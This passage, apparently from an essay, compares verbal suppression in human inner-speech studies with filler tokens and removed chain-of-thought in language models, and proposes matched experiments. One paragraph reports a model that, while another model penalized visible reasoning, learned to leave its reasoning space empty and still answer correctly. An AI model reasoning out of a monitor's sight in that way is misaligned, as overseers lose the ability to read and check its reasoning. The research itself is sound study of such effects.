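Other side tasks can also lower a model's accuracy. In *Extraneous Cognitive Load in Large Language Models*, Gupta, Liu and Zou (2026) gave five open models a problem along with a side task. The table shows the models' average accuracy.

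| Main task | No side task | Remembering three words | Counting keywords | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math word problems | 88.3% | 88.5% | 82.2% | 85.1% |
| Following a chain of facts | 97.2% | 95.9% | 94.8% | 94.3% |
| Analogies | 45.0% | 38.5% | 40.8% | 38.6% |

Suppression assumes that two tasks interfere most when they need the same resource. The scores on math problems don't fit that assumption well, because counting keywords lowered them more than arithmetic did. The side tasks also tended to lengthen the prompts, and a prompt with a side task was longer than one without about 79% of the time. The losses may therefore be partly due to prompt length, and the study had no equally long but undemanding side task for comparison.

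A model can sometimes take on a second task without getting worse at the first. Baherwani and colleagues told Claude Opus 4.5 to multiply two numbers but to reply "N/A" if the product was odd. It correctly replied "N/A" for 44.5% of the odd products with counting filler, up from 33.5% without filler. Its accuracy on the other multiplications was the same as when it had no second task. Qwen3-235B rose from 0% to 98.8% on the odd products but did substantially worse on the rest. It may have used a shortcut, since a product is odd exactly when both numbers are odd, which can be checked from their last digits alone.

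Researchers would therefore need to test a matched load for models before using it as a control, just as psychologists need to test whether tapping is as demanding as repeating a word. They would have to show that the load lowers a model's accuracy on some task where written reasoning does not help.

Familiarity is a separate problem. People can practice repeating a word until it is easy, and researchers can train a model with filler, but training does not reliably make filler more useful. When Baherwani and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-235B on multiplication with filler, the model quickly began using some fillers more than others. But the share of problems it solved at least once in eight attempts was only 1.07 points higher with filler than without.

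### What keeps running without the words

While repeating "the", a person can still use a result they worked out a second earlier. When the numbers stayed in view, Furst and Hitch's students carried digits from one column to the next and made no more errors with suppression than without it. Using a carry depends on an earlier result, so suppression leaves at least some dependent steps intact. A model processing a row of dots can pass results only upward through its layers, never back to the first layer.

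Filler therefore removes the feedback between steps along with the words, so the performance gap between filler and written reasoning reflects the loss of both. In Hao and colleagues' test on school math problems, wordless feedback closed more than half of the gap between pause tokens and written reasoning, leaving less than half that the words themselves could account for.

People differ from models here in degree. Someone who silently says "eighty-three" and then adds 28 is also using words to feed a result back into their thinking, and suppression disrupts this much as filler removes the written 83. But the person can still picture the digits, hold up fingers or keep the number in mind less verbally, and can take longer if that is slower, whereas more dots don't help a model that has used all its layers.

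The selective effect of suppression is therefore less likely to include the loss of serial computation than the gap that remains with filler tokens. This makes suppression the better test of what words add to a process that otherwise continues, if it does remove the words.

### Checking that the words are gone

A researcher who supplies both the filler dots and the word "Answer:" knows exactly what text comes between the question and the model's answer. If the model writes the filler itself, the researcher can still see any reasoning it includes with it.

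Psychologists can't check in the same way. A person may repeat "the" in perfect time and still think "eighty-three" between repetitions. Muscle recordings can help detect inner speech when people are otherwise silent, but saying "the" aloud uses many of the same muscles and would probably hide the signal.

In *What the online manipulation of linguistic activity can tell us about language*, Perry and Lupyan (2013) add that people can divide their effort between two tasks in different ways, and that this division is hard to measure or control.

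When researchers remove a model's reasoning text, the content may still remain in its internal states, as it did in DeepSeek V3. But they can confirm that the text is gone and then look for the content elsewhere. When they try to block inner speech in people, they cannot confirm that either the words or the content are gone.

### The best case for each design

Suppressing inner speech is most convincing as a test when it removes a pattern that only language should produce. Perry and Lupyan describe a study of color perception by Winawer and colleagues (2007). Russian has separate everyday words for light and dark blue, and Russian speakers seem to perceive a larger difference between the two. If this is because they silently name the colors, a verbal second task should reduce the effect and a non-verbal one should not, and the researchers found both results. Distraction alone might make every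 comparison harder, but there is no obvious reason it would make the boundary between two Russian words matter less.

The main reply is that an advantage can disappear for other reasons. If the verbal task was more demanding than the non-verbal one, the extra demand may have hidden a small effect. Perry and Lupyan go further, writing that psychologists have "no working theory of verbal interference". In their view, the method treats language as a single system that can be switched off, although the brain activity involved in language is widely distributed. This objection is strongest when researchers have only an average drop in accuracy, and weakest when a theory predicted exactly which effect would disappear.

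Researchers can avoid the second task by using brain stimulation instead. Transcranial direct current stimulation passes a weak current through the scalp to make activity in part of the brain more or less likely. Perry and Lupyan report that reducing activity over Broca's area, which is involved in producing speech, impaired people's ability to form categories based on one feature, such as green things. Verbal interference impairs the same ability, and the burden of doing two tasks can't easily explain why both methods have this effect. But this method also relies on the assumption that it disturbs little besides language, and as of 2013 no study had compared it directly with verbal interference.

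The strongest argument for the filler design is exact control. A researcher can give the same model the same thousand problems in every condition without memory or fatigue affecting the results. For example, Baherwani and colleagues trained Qwen3-235B to answer the second of two math questions, while another model penalized any reasoning about that question in the text for the first. The trained model filled the first space with empty text and answered 96.5% of the second questions correctly. Accuracy fell to 94.4% when the researchers deleted the text, but a single random token in its place restored accuracy completely, so the position had to be filled but the content did not matter.

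Comparing text with no text would have led to the wrong conclusion here, and testing a meaningless replacement corrected it. But the result is this easy to interpret only when the replacement works as well as the original. If written reasoning had done better than the random token, the difference could have come from the content, the feedback or the form of the text. Filler is therefore better for showing that a model did not need particular words than for finding out why a model needed them.

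### What each result allows researchers to conclude

| Result | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating a word and tapping do equal harm | People did not depend on rehearsing the sounds of words | Abbreviated inner speech, a switch to another strategy, or harm done by tapping itself |
| Repeating a word does more harm than well-matched tapping | People were using inner speech | Whether they needed it |
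| Filler does as well as written reasoning | The model did not need the written text | Whether its internal states held the same content |
| Written reasoning does better than filler | The model used something that writing supplies | Whether that was content, feedback or a familiar format |

*Shared Principles of Individuation Underpin Object–Event Correspondences Cross‐Linguistically* compares how speakers of English and Mandarin divide what they see into events. If the groups differ because people silently describe the scenes, verbal interference should remove the difference. By the study's logic, a difference that persists means the two groups think about events differently even when they aren't using language. That conclusion holds only if the interference stopped people from describing the scenes to themselves.

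People can also compensate by switching to another strategy. If they do, a null result would show that inner speech was unnecessary, but not that they normally work without it. Asking people afterward how they solved the problems would help reveal a switch, as would measuring their speed, since a new method is often slower at first.

A model that does no better with filler than when it answers immediately may still be capable of benefiting from the extra positions. Pfau and colleagues found that the same kind of small network learned to use dots after training on one form of written solution, but generally not after training on another. Boman makes the general point that a model's failure on a test does not establish that its architecture makes success impossible.

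Positive results have a similar limit. Boman calls a system sensitive to an intervention when the intervention changes its average error rate. If adding correct reasoning lowers the error rate from 60% to 10%, the sensitivity is 50 points. The drop shows that the reasoning made a difference. It doesn't show that the lack of reasoning was the only cause of the errors, because changing the text also changes everything the model computes afterward. The same applies when suppression raises a person's error rate.

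In both people and models, a drop in performance when words are blocked or replaced shows that the words were being used, but not that they were necessary. After training that gradually removed its written steps, Qwen3-8B scored within a few points of the accuracy it had reached on competition mathematics with written reasoning. A large drop on the first day of that training would have shown only that the model had been using written steps until then.

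Verbal reasoning can also make performance worse. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) describes this effect in both people and models, on tasks that include learning an artificial grammar and recognizing faces. The paper explicitly compares people and models, but it looks at adding words instead of removing them. The models did more processing when they wrote out their reasoning, and their accuracy still fell, so a lack of processing can't be the cause.

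On such tasks, suppression should hurt people's performance less than tapping does, and might even improve it, as it did when Brandimonte and colleagues' participants memorized drawings. Models should do better with filler than with written reasoning, which would make the remaining gap negative. Finding both results on the same task would be stronger evidence about the content of words than finding that suppression and filler both hurt performance, because neither a burdensome second task nor a lack of feedback would explain an improvement.

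### A better matched pair of experiments

Suppressing inner speech leaves step-by-step processing running, so its closest counterpart in a model is feedback without words, such as Hao and colleagues' continuous thoughts. The closest a person can come to a model's immediate answer is to work under suppression with a very short deadline. The experiments proposed below use both correspondences, and no published study appears to have run them.

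People and models would add the same four two-digit numbers, one after another. The numbers would stay on the screen for people, because a model's question stays in its input. People would have to remember only the subtotals.

People would repeat "the" twice a second or tap a foot at the same rate, after a separate test had shown that the two were equally distracting. The short deadline would leave barely enough time to read the numbers and type a total. The long deadline might be twice the time each person needs when undisturbed. Because they would type the total, people could keep repeating the word until they finished. The researchers would record every missed beat.

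Models would answer immediately, after filler tokens, after continuous thoughts fed back without words, or after written reasoning. The last three conditions would use the same number of tokens or continuous thoughts. All four would need comparable training, since Hao and colleagues found that training in stages could by itself raise accuracy.

The invented percentages below show what three rival explanations predict for people.

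| Explanation | Repeating, short | Repeating, long | Tapping, short | Tapping, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words are needed to hold the subtotals | 20% | 35% | 25% | 85% |
| Any extra processing is enough | 20% | 85% | 20% | 85% |
| Dependent steps are needed, but not words | 20% | 85% | 20% | 85% |

And these are the predictions for models.

| Explanation | Immediate | Filler | Wordless feedback | Written reasoning |
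|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words are needed to hold the subtotals | 20% | 25% | 35% | 85% |
| Any extra processing is enough | 20% | 85% | 85% | 85% |
| Dependent steps are needed, but not words | 20% | 25% | 85% | 85% |

If words are needed to hold the subtotals, extra time should help people much more while they tap than while they repeat "the". In the table, the long deadline adds 60 points with tapping and 15 with repetition. Models should improve greatly only when they write, because neither dots nor wordless feedback gives them a subtotal in words.

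If any extra processing is enough, people should gain as much from the long deadline while repeating "the" as while tapping, so the selective effect should be zero. Models should do as well with a row of dots as with written reasoning. The theory of transformers makes this unlikely for long enough chains of additions, but a large model may be able to add four numbers within its layers.

If the task needs steps that depend on earlier ones but doesn't need words, models should do poorly with filler and well with wordless feedback. People should get the same results as under the previous explanation, because a few extra seconds let the brain do both more processing and more steps in a row. The human experiment can therefore show whether extra time without words is enough, but only the model experiment can show which kind of processing matters.

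Real results would probably fall between these patterns. Comparing the sizes of the effects directly would also make little sense, because 15 points gained from six seconds and 15 points gained from 100 dots are different quantities. The useful comparison is which conditions differ in each experiment.

Two extra conditions would help rule out simple disturbance. In the first, people would add pairs of numbers, which leaves no subtotal to remember. If repeating "the" still hurt performance more than tapping did, the likely cause would be that repetition is more demanding. In the second, models would get a row of dots followed by written reasoning. Any drop in performance compared with written reasoning alone would show how much the dots disturb them.

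A high score with wordless feedback would show that the model did not need words, but it might still have needed content, because the feedback could carry a subtotal in another form. To test for content, researchers could replace a continuous thought with one from another sum and see whether the answer moved toward that sum's total. A rough equivalent for people would be to have them repeat a number instead of "the". If people use what they say, repeating the correct subtotal should help, and repeating a wrong one should do more harm than repeating "the".

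Finally, both groups could practice. If the selective effect shrank over several sessions while people kept up the repetition, that would mean they had been using inner speech without needing it. If it did not shrink, they may have needed inner speech, or only more time to learn another method. Further training without written steps would test the same thing in models.
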